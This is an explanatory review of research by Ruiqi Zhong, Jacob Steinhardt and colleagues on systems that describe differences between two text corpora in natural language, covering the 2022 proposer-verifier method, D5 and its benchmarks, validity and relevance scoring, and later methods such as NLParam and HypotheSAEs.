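# Describing Differences Between Datasets in Natural Language: The Work of Ruiqi Zhong, Jacob Steinhardt and Colleagues

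## What the task is and how the systems work

Describing differences between datasets in natural language is a machine learning task. A program receives two large collections of text and produces a short phrase that is true of texts in one collection more often than of texts in the other. Suppose doctors want to compare the side effects of drugs A and B using thousands of reports from patients who took each one. A useful answer would be that patients on drug A more often mention feelings of paranoia. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used this invented example to introduce their version of the task in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*. Without such a program, the doctors would have to form a hunch from the reports they happened to read, then work through both collections to check it.

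The work comes from a group at UC Berkeley around Ruiqi Zhong, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt. In January 2022, *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) introduced a system in which GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, proposes phrases describing how two collections of text differ, and another model checks them. The 2023 paper by Zhong and colleagues, presented at the NeurIPS conference that December, added a statement of what the user wants to find out. Zhong and colleagues named this task D5, for goal-driven discovery of differences between text distributions via language descriptions. Both systems compare two collections, Corpus A and Corpus B, which together are called a corpus pair.

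Zhong and his colleagues built the 2022 system partly to save time, since finding a pattern by hand can mean reading hundreds of samples. They also hoped that automatic descriptions would help people oversee complicated machine learning systems, for instance by reporting how the data a model encounters in use differs from its training data. In a blog post, *early 2022 paper round up* (2022), Steinhardt wrote that human supervision does not by itself make AI safe, because people cannot easily understand the consequences of intervening on complex systems. He suggested that an AI system might help by processing more data than a person could read and then explaining it. The paper's experiments tested the quality of the descriptions, not whether they helped anyone oversee an AI system better.

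Many questions can be posed as comparisons between two corpora. A researcher can label a cluster of similar texts by comparing it with all the other clusters, or look for a flaw in a spam filter's training data by comparing the spam with the legitimate messages. Steinhardt's post also suggests comparing inputs to learn what activates a single neuron in a network.

### What older tools give

Researchers had statistical tools for comparing texts long before 2022. Naive Bayes, one of the simplest, estimates how strongly each word indicates one corpus over the other, so an analyst can look at the highest-ranked words. N-gram models identify distinctive phrases in a similar way. A topic model finds the main themes in a set of documents, but it represents each theme as a probability distribution over words, and the analyst has to name it.

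In the D5 paper, Zhong and colleagues compared their system with naive Bayes on synthetic corpora whose differences they already knew. In one problem, they asked how an English corpus and a German one differed in topic. Naive Bayes returned common articles such as "the" and "die", because articles separate English from German more reliably than any topic word does. The method has no input for the analyst's question, so it picks up any feature that distinguishes the corpora.

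Word lists did better where single words show the difference. "Yo" pointed to rap lyrics, and a list with "rank", "higher" and "university" hinted at changes in college rankings, though the reader still had to guess the common thread. Word lists did worse on the style of biblical scripture, which shows mainly in sentence structure. The authors acknowledge that naive Bayes has one clear advantage, which is that an analyst can trace exactly why a word ranks where it does. Nobody can do that with a large neural network. They recommend using D5 alongside the older methods.

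### Predicates and classification accuracy

The systems express a difference as a predicate, a short phrase that is true or false of a single text. For example, "mentions family" is true of "My daughter loves me" and false of "I'm going to school". A predicate describes a difference between two corpora if it is true of a larger share of the texts in one than in the other.

The 2022 paper scores such phrases by how well they help a person tell the two corpora apart. The person is given the description and one random text from each corpus, without labels, and has to say which text came from which corpus. Classification accuracy, or CA, is the share of such pairs that the person sorts correctly. A worthless description gives a CA of 0.5, the same as guessing, and a perfect one gives 1.

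Measuring CA with people is slow and expensive. In slides for their conference talk, Zhong and colleagues put the cost of judging one description on 100 pairs of texts at about $10. They also sketched a deliberately naive procedure that lists every possible sentence, has people test each one, and keeps the best. Their system replaces the listing and the human testing with language models. A proposer suggests a few promising predicates, and a verifier imitates the human judges.

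A description can score well on CA by separating the corpora, without covering everything that separates them. A commenter on Steinhardt's post made this point about the word "differences" in the paper's title. The commenter wrote that the method only finds a hypothesis that does a good job of telling where a text came from, and that this hypothesis need not capture most of the differences. The authors noted that one short sentence is sometimes not enough and that several different ones may be equally plausible, so their system returns a ranked list.

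### The 2022 system step by step

The first step is to choose sample texts from each corpus. If the two corpora overlap heavily, a handful of random texts from each won't show how they differ. Zhong and his colleagues therefore trained RoBERTa, a smaller language model that works well as a classifier, to predict which corpus a text came from. They kept the texts on which the classifier was most confident, since these best show what sets each corpus apart.

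GPT-3 then receives five of these texts from each corpus, followed by the words "the difference between them is", and completes the sentence. The program repeats this with different sets of texts until it has 60 candidate descriptions.

Ten texts are very little evidence. If three of the five texts from Corpus A happen to mention the weather, the proposer may well suggest weather, regardless of what the thousands of other texts contain. The verifier therefore tests each candidate on more texts. It is a version of the question-answering model UnifiedQA that the researchers trained further to judge which of two texts a candidate fits better. The program runs the verifier on 400 random pairs for each candidate, estimates CA from the answers, ranks the 60 candidates and returns the top five.

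With 400 pairs, random sampling gives each estimate a standard error of at most 0.025, so most of the risk comes from the verifier's mistakes. The verifier was about a sixteenth the size of the largest proposer, and Zhong and his colleagues called the re-ranking imperfect. Users can also look beyond the top five on the list.

### Where the training data came from

GPT-3 did poorly at this task without further training. On a benchmark of 54 corpus pairs, the 13-billion-parameter version matched a human description 7% of the time on its own and 61% of the time with fine-tuning and re-ranking. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on examples of one task. Each example here had to contain two groups of texts and a correct statement of how they differ, and no large collection of such examples existed.

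Zhong and colleagues built a dataset by starting with descriptions, or hypotheses, and having GPT-3 write texts to fit them, because this is easier for a language model than describing a group of texts. They curated 302 hypotheses by hand, including "is about school life", "describes cooking" and "contains internet emoticons". For "is about money", one of GPT-3's texts was "There's a recession going on and cash flow is scarce." GPT-3's texts did not always fit the hypotheses, so crowdworkers checked them.

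Both models were trained on the same data. The proposer learned to generate the hypothesis from the texts, and the verifier learned to identify which of two texts fit a given hypothesis.

An appendix to the paper puts the parts into one probabilistic formula. Write h for a description, X for the texts and Y for the labels that record which corpus each text came from. Then

p(h | X, Y) ∝ p(h) × p(Y₁ | X₁, h) × p(Y₂ | X₂, h) × …

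Under this formula, a description is more probable the more plausible it was beforehand and the better it predicts which dataset each text came from. The verifier estimates the individual terms p(Y | X, h). The proposer estimates the left-hand side directly from a few texts, and the GPT-3 model that generated the training texts estimates p(X | Y, h). Zhong and colleagues did not implement the formula, but offered it as a way to think about later designs, such as one in which the models generate training data for each other without human checks.

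### What D5 changes

As with naive Bayes, the user cannot tell the 2022 system what to look for. Given English and German corpora, it could correctly report that one is in English, but a user interested in topics would learn nothing useful from that. D5 adds the user's goal to the proposer's prompt. In the D5 paper's collection of real problems, each goal also states how the two corpora came about, who is asking and which property that person wants to understand.

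Zhong and colleagues also changed the proposer to text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, and did not fine-tune it. The prompt holds up to 25 texts from each corpus instead of five, and the program drops some when they are too long to fit. RoBERTa still ranks the texts by how typical they are. The program draws texts first from the top 5% of that ranking, then from the top 20%, then from all of it, until it again has 60 candidates. It also balances the samples so that no single word appears far more often in the texts from one corpus. Without this step, the proposer tends to generate candidates that a simple word count would have found, such as one corpus using the word "hey" more often.

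Many raw proposals are claims about a whole corpus, such as "is more likely to include slang", which cannot be checked against a single text. D5 therefore detects comparative words and has GPT-3 rewrite the phrase as "includes slang". This step misses some cases. In a comparison of American Airlines and Delta reviews, the proposer produced "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Read literally, that can be true only of the American Airlines reviews, even if Delta's passengers complain about staff just as much.

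### Validity and relevance

D5 scores a predicate on two criteria. Validity asks whether the difference is real:

V = (average truth of the predicate in Corpus A) − (average truth in Corpus B)

V runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the predicate is equally common on both sides. The truth of a predicate on one text is a number between 0 and 1, averaged from the answers of three crowdworkers. "Certainly Yes" counts as 1, "Likely Yes" as 0.75, "Neutral" as 0.5, and so on down to 0. A worker can also answer that the question is confusing, which counts as two scores of 0.5, so it pulls the average towards 0.5 more than "Neutral" does. If two workers answer "Certainly Yes" and the third is confused, the text scores 0.75.

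The instructions warned workers against a halo effect, in which a text seems to satisfy a predicate because it satisfies a related one. For example, a worker might wrongly judge that a happy remark about a flight mentions a good breakfast. Some predicates are vague even to careful workers. It is unclear whether "I woke up this morning" satisfies "mentions people", since it mentions only the speaker. Zhong and his colleagues had already cautioned in 2022 that a phrase such as "is offensive" has no fixed meaning, because readers from different backgrounds disagree about what is offensive.

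Relevance measures whether the predicate answers the user's question. Suppose a user compares high-scoring and low-scoring student essays to learn about writing style. The predicate "achieves higher scores" would have very high validity but tell the user nothing about style. Raters score each predicate 2, 1 or 0. In this example, writing in the first person earns a 2 because it is a matter of style, using the word "I" earns a 1 because it only hints at a style, and arguing for abortion earns a 0. Because relevance depends on judgement, Zhong and colleagues hid from the raters which system had produced each predicate. No step inside D5 filters candidates by relevance, so keeping the proposer on the subject depends on the prompt alone.

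### Checking candidates in D5

Paying crowdworkers to rate every candidate would be too expensive, so D5 uses a model instead to compute an approximation, V′. This verifier, which the D5 paper calls the validator, is an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Flan-T5. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned it on crowdworkers' ratings of 3,138 pairs of a predicate and a text. In the notes to their released code, they report that this training raised its rank correlation with human ratings from 0.664 to 0.765. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model and people ranked all the pairs in the same order. When they ran D5 on a real problem, they used a verifier trained without any ratings from that problem.

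A statistical test then compares the verifier's scores on the two corpora and gives a significance value, p′. D5 discards every candidate with p′ above 0.001 and reports the rest. It then repeats the process to find predicates more common in Corpus B.

If all 60 candidates were worthless, at least one would pass the cut-off by chance in only about six runs in a hundred. But with 8,000 texts on each side, even a gap of less than three percentage points is enough to pass, so a user has to look at V′ as well as p′. The test also doesn't protect against a verifier that consistently misreads one corpus, because it can't distinguish that error from a real difference.

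Overfitting is a further risk, because the proposer and the verifier work on the same texts. Zhong and colleagues therefore split each corpus into two halves. D5 uses only the exploration half, and human judges measure V on samples from the validation half. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) still separates proposing from checking. A language model proposes a difference between two AI models from about 20 paired samples of their responses, and a blinded test on held-out data checks it.

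### How V and CA relate

The two papers score descriptions on different scales, but in simple cases one score can be converted into the other. If a predicate is true of 70% of the texts in Corpus A and 20% of those in Corpus B, its validity is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

To estimate CA, the 2022 system puts each pair of texts to the verifier in both orders. If the predicate favours the text from Corpus A, the pair counts as 1. If it favours the text from Corpus B, the pair counts as 0. If it favours neither, the pair is a tie and counts as one half, the expected result of a guess. For random pairs in the example:

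- The predicate is true of the Corpus A text only in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of pairs.
- It is true of the Corpus B text only in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of pairs.
- It is true of both or of neither in the remaining 38%.

CA is therefore 0.56 + 0.38/2 = 0.75. For any two percentages, CA = (1 + V)/2. This formula appears in neither paper and is included here as an illustration. It assumes that the predicate is either true or false of each text.

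The rule does not hold for graded properties. If every text in Corpus A scores 0.6 for politeness and every text in Corpus B scores 0.5, V is only 0.1. But a judge who compares one text from each corpus at a time would sort every pair correctly, so CA would be 1.

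## Controlled tests of the descriptions

A phrase with a high CA or V may not be the difference a knowledgeable person would name. Testing whether it is requires pairs of corpora whose main difference is already known. In 2022, Zhong and colleagues took such pairs from 54 existing text classification tasks.

### The 54-task benchmark

Each task divides texts into two classes, such as sentences with and without grammatical errors. The tasks came from an earlier project, along with short human-written descriptions of the positive class, about two per task. Zhong and colleagues used the positive class as Corpus A and the negative class as Corpus B, then compared the system's top five phrases with these descriptions.

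They tested five versions of the system and rated all 1,350 phrases themselves, without knowing which version had produced which phrase. The ratings had four levels:

- A: mostly the same meaning as a human description, such as "is about sports" for "is related to sports".
- B: close but different.
- C: correlated with the right answer but different in meaning, such as "is about earthquake" for texts about people who need shelter.
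- D: unrelated.

The table counts tasks by the best rating among the five phrases.

| Version | A | B | C | D | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 175B proposer, with verifier | 31 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 41 (76%) |
| Fine-tuned 13B proposer, with verifier | 22 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 33 (61%) |
| 13B proposer without fine-tuning, with verifier | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 | 17 (31%) |
| 13B proposer without fine-tuning or verifier | 4 | 0 | 6 | 44 | 4 (7%) |
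| Proposer limited to its training hypotheses, with verifier | 5 | 5 | 21 | 23 | 10 (19%) |

The last row is a check on memorisation. Some of the hypotheses used for fine-tuning were close to the benchmark's answers, so the proposer might have done well by repeating them. A proposer that could only repeat the fine-tuning hypotheses found a close match on 10 tasks, compared with 33 for the fine-tuned version of the smaller model.

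The verifier raised the count from 4 to 17 for a proposer without fine-tuning. Both fine-tuned versions used the verifier, so the test doesn't show how much it adds to a fine-tuned proposer. Zhong and colleagues lacked the resources to investigate this systematically, but they noticed that the fine-tuned proposer still produced some phrases that were unrelated or about a single text, and that the verifier helped to remove them.

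Scoring each task by the best of five phrases is also generous. A user who read only the top phrase from the best version would have found an A or a B on 32 of the 54 tasks (59%). Reading the second phrase as well would have raised that to 40 tasks and doubled the number of A ratings from 13 to 26. The verifier therefore often ranked a nearly correct description above a better one.

Some of the six D ratings for the best version were clear failures. For example, its best phrase for questions that ask about an entity was "contains a word that rhymes with 'tree'". Two other D ratings came from a dataset whose human description was inaccurate, so the benchmark counted a better description as wrong.

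Rating phrases by hand is slow, and Zhong and colleagues also tried BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two pieces of text are. It scored the best version 0.930 and the worst 0.899, although the human ratings had put them at 41 and 4 tasks. It also scored the proposer limited to its training hypotheses above the one without fine-tuning, which reverses their order in the last column of the table. The human ratings are the better evidence, but they cover only 54 tasks from about ten published sources, and some of the tasks are two sides of one question, such as texts for and against abortion rights.

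### SYND5: following a goal despite a distractor

The 2022 benchmark involves no user goals, so Zhong and colleagues built SYND5 to test whether D5 follows them. SYND5 is a set of 300 artificial problems in which the most obvious difference between the datasets is the wrong answer.

GPT-4 and Claude wrote 54,000 texts, each with a set topic, genre and language. For example, one was to be a rap in French about a sports team recruiting athletes. In each problem, one of these three properties is the goal and another is the distractor. Suppose the goal is to compare topics and the distractor is language. The ten texts in Corpus A are all in English and the ten in Corpus B are all in French. The topics may be less cleanly separated, with 60%, 80% or 100% of Corpus A about sports and the same share of Corpus B about art. The correct answer is that Corpus A is about sports. "Is in English" counts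 as an error, even though it is true and easier to notice.

For each problem, the system submitted the candidate phrase with the highest V′, or a random candidate if it ran without the verifier. Claude v1.3 then judged whether the phrase meant the same as the reference answer.

| Proposer | Goal and verifier | Verifier only | Goal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
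| text-davinci-003 | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |

With GPT-4 as the proposer, the goal alone added 3 percentage points, the verifier alone added 10, and the two together added 22. One likely reason the combined gain exceeds the sum is that the verifier, which does not use the goal, favours the distractor whenever it is among the candidates, since the distractor is true of every text in one corpus and none in the other. Including the goal in the proposer's prompt keeps more distractors out of the candidates. The choice of GPT-4 mattered less than it appears from the table, because the cheaper GPT-3.5 also reached 27%.

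The accuracy of 27% is low partly because the scoring was strict. Many reference answers are narrow, and the judge's instructions gave "sports" and "sports team recruiting new members" as an example of a pair that is related but not equivalent. A phrase that named the right subject too broadly therefore scored nothing. When Zhong and colleagues also accepted related answers, the accuracy of GPT-4 with the goal and the verifier rose to 53%. The goal helped less under this looser scoring. GPT-4 reached 43% with the verifier alone, and without the verifier it scored 24% whether or not it had the goal.

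The researchers also built a version from real New York Times articles, which differed in topic and in the place they covered. GPT-4 scored 55% with both the goal and the verifier and 16% with neither, while GPT-3.5 scored 61% and 10%. The higher scores may be because the categories were broad, such as politics and the arts.

Each SYND5 problem has only ten texts on each side, so a whole problem can fit into a single prompt. SYND5 therefore tests attention to the goal more than the ability to find a pattern among thousands of texts, which is part of the problem D5 was meant to solve. There appears to be no published rerun of SYND5 on current models, which would probably do much better than the 2023 models originally tested.

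### Relevance on real problems

OPEND5, the collection of 675 real problems, has no reference answers, but people can still judge whether a proposal addresses the user's question. For 100 of these problems, Zhong and colleagues had text-davinci-003 generate four proposals each, two with the goal in the prompt and two without. Three authors rated the 400 proposals blind.

| Prompt | Rated 2 | Rated 1 | Rated 0 | Average |
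|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the goal | 79% | 9% | 12% | 1.68 |
| Without the goal | 52% | 16% | 32% | 1.20 |

The paper's introduction reports the improvement as 31%, which an appendix defines as the increase in proposals rated above 0. But the table lists the shares of such proposals as 88% and 68%, a difference of 20 percentage points.

The authors agreed with one another only moderately, but each gave higher ratings to the proposals made with the goal. They also rated novelty by asking whether someone could have thought of the idea in five minutes without seeing the data. Including the goal raised the average novelty rating from 0.97 to 1.24.

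Crowdworkers saw a much smaller difference, rating the proposals 1.56 on average with the goal and 1.44 without it, which is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). They barely agreed with the authors about which proposals were relevant (rank correlation 0.10). GPT-4's ratings were closer to the authors', with a correlation of 0.45 and averages of 1.49 with the goal and 1.12 without it. Zhong and colleagues regarded crowdworkers as noisy and relied on their own judgement. That is defensible because they understood the goals best, but they had also written those goals. All five groups of raters, three of them language models, gave higher average ratings with the goal, but the size of the difference depended heavily on who did the rating.

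The same paper reports a small experiment on whether a model can learn to make better proposals without human answers. The researchers used Flan-T5, because they could not fine-tune text-davinci-003, and gave it easy problems with four texts on each side. For each problem, the model generated eight descriptions, scored them itself, and trained on the one with the highest V′. After 30,000 such problems, average V′ on new problems rose from 0.22 to 0.37, while V, the validity as judged by crowdworkers, rose from 0.07 to 0.10. The increase in V was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but only a fifth of the increase in V′. Training on a verifier's scores evidently also favours descriptions that the verifier overrates.

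### Fitting several predicates at once

D5 scores each predicate separately, so it does not favour sets of predicates that explain a dataset well together. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by using predicates, which are phrases, as some of the parameters of ordinary statistical models. Most such models have parameters that are long lists of numbers, which a person has to interpret.

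The basic formula gives every text x in a dataset a probability:

p(x | φ, w) ∝ exp(w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …)

Each φ(x) is 1 if the predicate is true of the text and 0 if it is not, and each w is a weight. Suppose that "is in English" has weight −5 and "is sports-related" has weight 3. A sports article in Spanish then gets a total of 3, and an English article on another subject gets −5, so the model favours sports texts in other languages. Zhong and colleagues built three kinds of model from this idea:

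- In clustering, each cluster has one predicate, and each text belongs to the cluster that fits it best. A background cluster takes the texts that fit none.
- In a time series, the weights change gradually, so the model can describe a topic that becomes more common over the years.
- In classification, the predicates supply yes-or-no features for a logistic regression. Comparing a corpus pair is the case with two classes.

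Fitting these models is difficult because gradient descent, the standard way to train a model, works by making small changes to numbers, and one phrase can't be turned into another by small changes of this kind. The method therefore starts by replacing each predicate with a vector, which gradient descent can adjust. It also represents each text as an embedding, a vector that captures the text's meaning. The closer a text's vector is to the predicate's, the more the model treats the predicate as true of that text.

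To turn a vector back into words, the program ranks a sample of texts by how close they are to it and asks a language model what the texts near the top have in common. It keeps the five answers that best match the vector's behaviour. It then finds the least useful predicate in the current set, fits a new vector to replace it, and turns that vector into words. The researchers ran ten rounds of this.

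They tested the method on five collections of texts whose topics people had already labelled, and checked whether the clusters recovered those topics. They scored the match with F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

| Clustering method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.64 |
| GoalEx | 0.62 |
| Without vectors (random candidates) | 0.56 |
| Without repeated refinement | 0.53 |
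| Plain prompting | 0.27 |

GoalEx, a 2023 method by Zihan Wang, Jingbo Shang and Ruiqi Zhong, does only clustering and uses integer programming to choose the clusters. The general method performed about as well as GoalEx on average, but clearly worse on an encyclopedia dataset and clearly better on a collection of US congressional bills.

F1 measures whether a predicate picks out the right texts, so a predicate can score well even if its wording is inexact. For example, the method described a cluster of articles about athletes as "sports", which had an F1 of 0.98. It also merged animals and plants into a single cluster. When GPT-4 compared the wording of the learned and reference predicates, the full method scored 0.57 and plain prompting 0.45, a much smaller gap than in F1.

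The full method averaged 0.64 on artificial time series, compared with 0.40 for prompting. Shuffling the texts lowered its score to 0.47, so it used their order. On classification, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.51.

### Later comparisons

The 2024 method has to use a language model to check whether each candidate predicate is true of each text, which is slow and expensive. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a cheaper method, HypotheSAEs. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks each text's embedding into features, only a few of which are active for any one text. It selects the features that best predict an outcome, such as a speaker's party, and only then uses a language model to describe them.

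This order of work carries a risk, because a feature may predict the outcome well while its description does not. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on the loss. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that lack it, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then

S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ

where δ is small if the description is true of nearly the same texts as the feature. For a rare property, δ is roughly 1 minus the lower of precision and recall. If both are 0.9 and the feature has an S of 0.3, the description's S is at least about 0.2.

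They then compared HypotheSAEs with the 2024 framework, which they call NLParam after its code. In three tests, each method received texts labeled only by whether they belonged to any of several chosen topics, and had to identify those topics. HypotheSAEs reached F1 scores of 0.58, 0.47 and 0.67, compared with 0.15, 0.16 and 0.32 for NLParam. BERTopic, a topic model that cost 19 cents to run on a set of congressional speeches, also scored higher than NLParam in all three tests.

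On real data about headlines, restaurant reviews and those speeches, 45 of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs were statistically significant on new texts, compared with 24 of 60 from NLParam. For the speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while NLParam took 15 hours and cost $69.92, even though it used less than a fifth of the training data. Movva and colleagues were testing their own method, but they allowed competing methods up to 50 times its budget, and the gap in cost follows from how the two methods work.

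HypotheSAEs has not outperformed other methods in every test. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) compared it with HypoGeniC, which prompts a language model with labelled examples and keeps the hypotheses that predict best. Movva and colleagues had found HypoGeniC weaker on most measures. But with GPT-4o making the final predictions, HypoGeniC did better on all five small tasks taken from a standard benchmark. For example, it was 76% accurate at detecting deceptive texts, compared with 63% for HypotheSAEs. HypotheSAEs did slightly better on 40,000 congressional speeches, so it may need more data.

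*HypoForge* (2026) reports that both methods recovered reference hypotheses less often than simply prompting a language model. HypotheSAEs scored 0.21, HypoGeniC 0.47 and plain prompting 0.52. The paper's new system, a team of AI agents that criticise and revise one another's hypotheses, scored 0.65. Plain prompting had come last in the clustering tests of 2024. Stronger models may explain some of the change, but so may the kind of question, since a model can sometimes guess a plausible hypothesis from general knowledge alone. Neither of these 2026 papers tested D5 or NLParam.

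### The limits of a known answer

Tests with known answers are good for showing which parts of a system help, because every version is tested on the same problems. But a system can only get credit for finding what somebody has already written down, and any mistakes in the answers carry over into the scores. A researcher looking for something new has no reference answer, and usually checks instead whether a description predicts the label on new texts.

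Checking a description on texts set aside for testing can fail too. In speeches from the US Congress, HypotheSAEs found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" strongly predicted a Republican speaker, with p below 0.001. Sengupta and colleagues showed that the phrase is used mainly by whichever party holds the majority. The pattern reversed in sessions with a Democratic majority, but about 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority, so it still held in the test texts.

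## Findings in real data and how far to trust them

When nobody has written down the right answer, a description has to be checked another way. In 2022, Zhong and colleagues ran their system on several widely used datasets and checked the results by rereading an old paper, running a small experiment and asking crowdworkers.

### Patterns in familiar datasets

SUBJ is a collection of 10,000 sentences that Pang and Lee released in 2004. Several research groups, including Zhong's own, had used it to test whether language models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The 2022 system described the objective sentences as "is a plot summary of a film" and the subjective ones as "is a quote from a film review". Zhong and colleagues checked the original paper and found that this was literally true, because Pang and Lee had taken 5,000 review snippets from Rotten Tomatoes and 5,000 sentences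 from plot summaries on IMDb. A model can therefore do well on SUBJ by recognising film reviews, even if it can't recognise opinions in other kinds of text. The 54-task benchmark had counted descriptions like these as failures.

MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Zhong and colleagues gave their system only the second sentence of each pair, so nothing in the input could show a real contradiction. The system still found a difference, and described the contradictions with the phrases "contains a negative statement" and "has a negative verb". Other researchers had reported in 2018 that some models predict a contradiction whenever a word like "not" or "never" appears, regardless of the first sentence. The system found this known flaw, which suggests that it could find similar ones in datasets nobody has examined.

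In a popular collection of text messages, the system reported that spam "has a higher number of hyperlinks". To see whether this affected spam filters, Zhong and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier on the collection and gave it ten of their own research messages, all containing links. The classifier, which was 99% accurate on the original data, marked all ten as spam, but none once the researchers removed the links. Ten messages is a small sample, but because only the links changed, the result is good evidence that they caused the errors. The researchers admit that a simple rule would detect links more reliably than the system's verifier, and that the finding came mostly from the much larger proposer.

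They also compared the system with a person at labelling clusters. They grouped about 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia into 64 clusters and picked ten at random. One author read 20 sentences from each cluster and wrote a description, then chose the best of the system's top five. Based on crowdworkers' judgements, the chosen descriptions had an average CA of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for his own. The comparison covered only one person and ten clusters, and the system had five attempts at each cluster to his one. The result shows that a person choosing from the system's suggestions can do about as well as one writing from scratch.

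### Thirteen findings from OPEND5

Zhong and colleagues tested D5 much more broadly, running it on the 675 problems in OPEND5 and getting 3,296 descriptions. Of these problems, 278 come from the social sciences, 169 from the humanities, 131 from machine learning, 87 from business and 10 from health. The corpora average about 17,000 texts each. The researchers had added example hypotheses to each problem to steer the proposer, but they confirmed that the findings they reported were clearly different from these examples.

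Checking a description with crowdworkers was expensive, so they picked 21 by hand. They chose descriptions that were relevant to the goal, represented a likely use of the system, and needed no expert knowledge to judge. They also chose ones that seemed likely to reach statistical significance with fewer than 200 texts. Thirteen of the 21 passed. These are five of them:

| Comparison | Description | V | V′ |
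|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of Air Canada's low-cost airline and of Air Canada | "mentions lack of legroom" | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Trump's and Obama's speeches on immigrants | "refers to illegal immigrants as criminals" | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| News headlines from 2020 and 2019 | "discusses coronavirus-related topics" | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Happy moments described by women and by men | "mentions children or family" | 0.08 | 0.11 |
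| One cluster of poems and the rest | "uses vivid imagery and metaphors to convey a feeling" | 0.09 | 0.45 |

A V of 0.16 could mean that 20% of the low-cost airline's reviews complain about legroom, compared with 4% of Air Canada's. Some of the findings, such as the coronavirus one, are obvious, but an airline could act on a complaint about legroom.

Testing 21 descriptions makes it more likely that some will pass by luck. Zhong and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter threshold to limit the expected share of false findings among those kept. They capped that share at 10%, so about one of the 13 might be false. The weakest finding, with a V of only 0.03 and a p-value of 0.0703, was that headlines from 2010 mentioned disasters and crimes more often than those from 2014. Under the usual formula, the limit for the thirteenth of 21 results is 13/21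 × 0.10, or about 0.062, so applying it strictly would have kept only 12.

The 10% error rate applies only to findings that passed this test. Crowdworkers did not check the other 3,275 descriptions. The 21 they did check were among the most promising, not a random sample, and eight still failed. Those eight may still be true, because the researchers chose the sample sizes assuming V would be as large as V′. V was much smaller, so the tests were weaker than planned.

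The crowdwork for the 21 cost about $1,500, or $71 each. At that rate, checking all 3,296 would have cost about $235,000. A D5 user who can't pay for human checks has to rely on V′ alone.

### Why V′ is higher than V

V′ was higher than V in all 13 cases, with a mean of 0.29 compared with 0.12. The two scores ranked the findings in a similar order (rank correlation 71%). V′ is therefore more useful for deciding what to look at first than for estimating the size of a difference. Zhong and colleagues called V′ an "informative yet unreliable" signal and expected better verifiers to narrow the gap.

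The gap always runs in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The estimates of V are rough, since each comes from fewer than 200 texts. Based on the p-value for legroom, its V could plausibly be between about 0.06 and 0.26, but even 0.26 is well below the V′ of 0.38.

One possible cause is a verifier that wrongly accepts a larger share of the texts in Corpus A than in Corpus B. If it wrongly accepted an extra 10% of the texts in both, the errors would cancel out and V′ would not change. The imbalance could happen if the verifier counts any complaint about an uncomfortable seat as a complaint about legroom, and such complaints are more common in reviews of the low-cost airline. The researchers had warned crowdworkers against the same halo effect.

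Selection probably contributed too. D5 keeps candidates with strong verifier scores, and the researchers then picked those likely to pass a small test. Both steps favour predicates that the verifier overrates. V′ also came from the exploration half of the data and V from the validation half, so any overfitting would raise only V′. Keeping just the 13 findings with a significant V narrowed the gap by removing cases where V was low, so the gap across all 21 was probably larger.

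The crowdworkers' rating scale may also have made V smaller. If they give an average of 0.8 to texts that fit a predicate and 0.2 to texts that don't, because some of them answer "Likely" instead of "Certainly", a true difference of 0.38 would come out as 0.38 × 0.6, or about 0.23. But the verifier was trained on the same kind of ratings, so its scores may also have been less extreme, in which case the rating scale would explain less of the gap.

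The published figures don't show how much each cause contributed. The gap was small for coronavirus, which is easy to recognise in a headline, and much larger for vivid imagery, which is a matter of taste. That would fit a verifier that is less accurate on vague predicates. But the gap was slightly larger again for references to pop culture, which are more concrete than vivid imagery, and 13 cases are too few to be sure.

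### Correlation and cause

A high V shows that two corpora differ, but not why. For example, when describing happy moments, women mentioned children or family more often than men did. Zhong and colleagues note that this doesn't mean family matters more to women's relationships, because women might simply mention other people of all kinds more often. The crowdworkers might also have associated women's activities with family and rated the texts accordingly. The researchers suggest having a language model propose alternative explanations to test, and they warn that careless use of D5 could reinforce stereotypes.

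Researchers can also easily attach an explanation to a finding after the fact. In another of the 13 cases, the researchers trained one model on MNLI and another on SNLI, a similar dataset based on image captions. They looked at MNLI examples that only one of the models got right. According to the paper, informal language was more common in the examples where only the SNLI model was right. The researchers suggest this is because MNLI contains more informal speech, which helped the MNLI model. But that would predict more informal language where only the MNLI model was right. Either they swapped the two datasets in their account or the explanation doesn't fit the finding.

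A newer approach is to compare texts only within similar groups. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives the example of national parks, a topic that helps to predict a US politician's party. Parks aren't an especially partisan subject, but some states have much more public land than others. Comparing politicians from the same state should remove the misleading part of the pattern.

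Xu and colleagues' method builds on HypotheSAEs. It subtracts the group average from each text's feature strengths and from the label that records which corpus the text came from, so only differences within groups remain. It also gives small groups extra weight so that large ones don't dominate. In a test on summaries of congressional bills, they looked for differences within three topics that were rare in one corpus. In the hardest version, the new method had an F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.23 for HypotheSAEs' feature selection. Some of this advantage came from being told which topics mattered, but a language model given the same information scored only 0.08.

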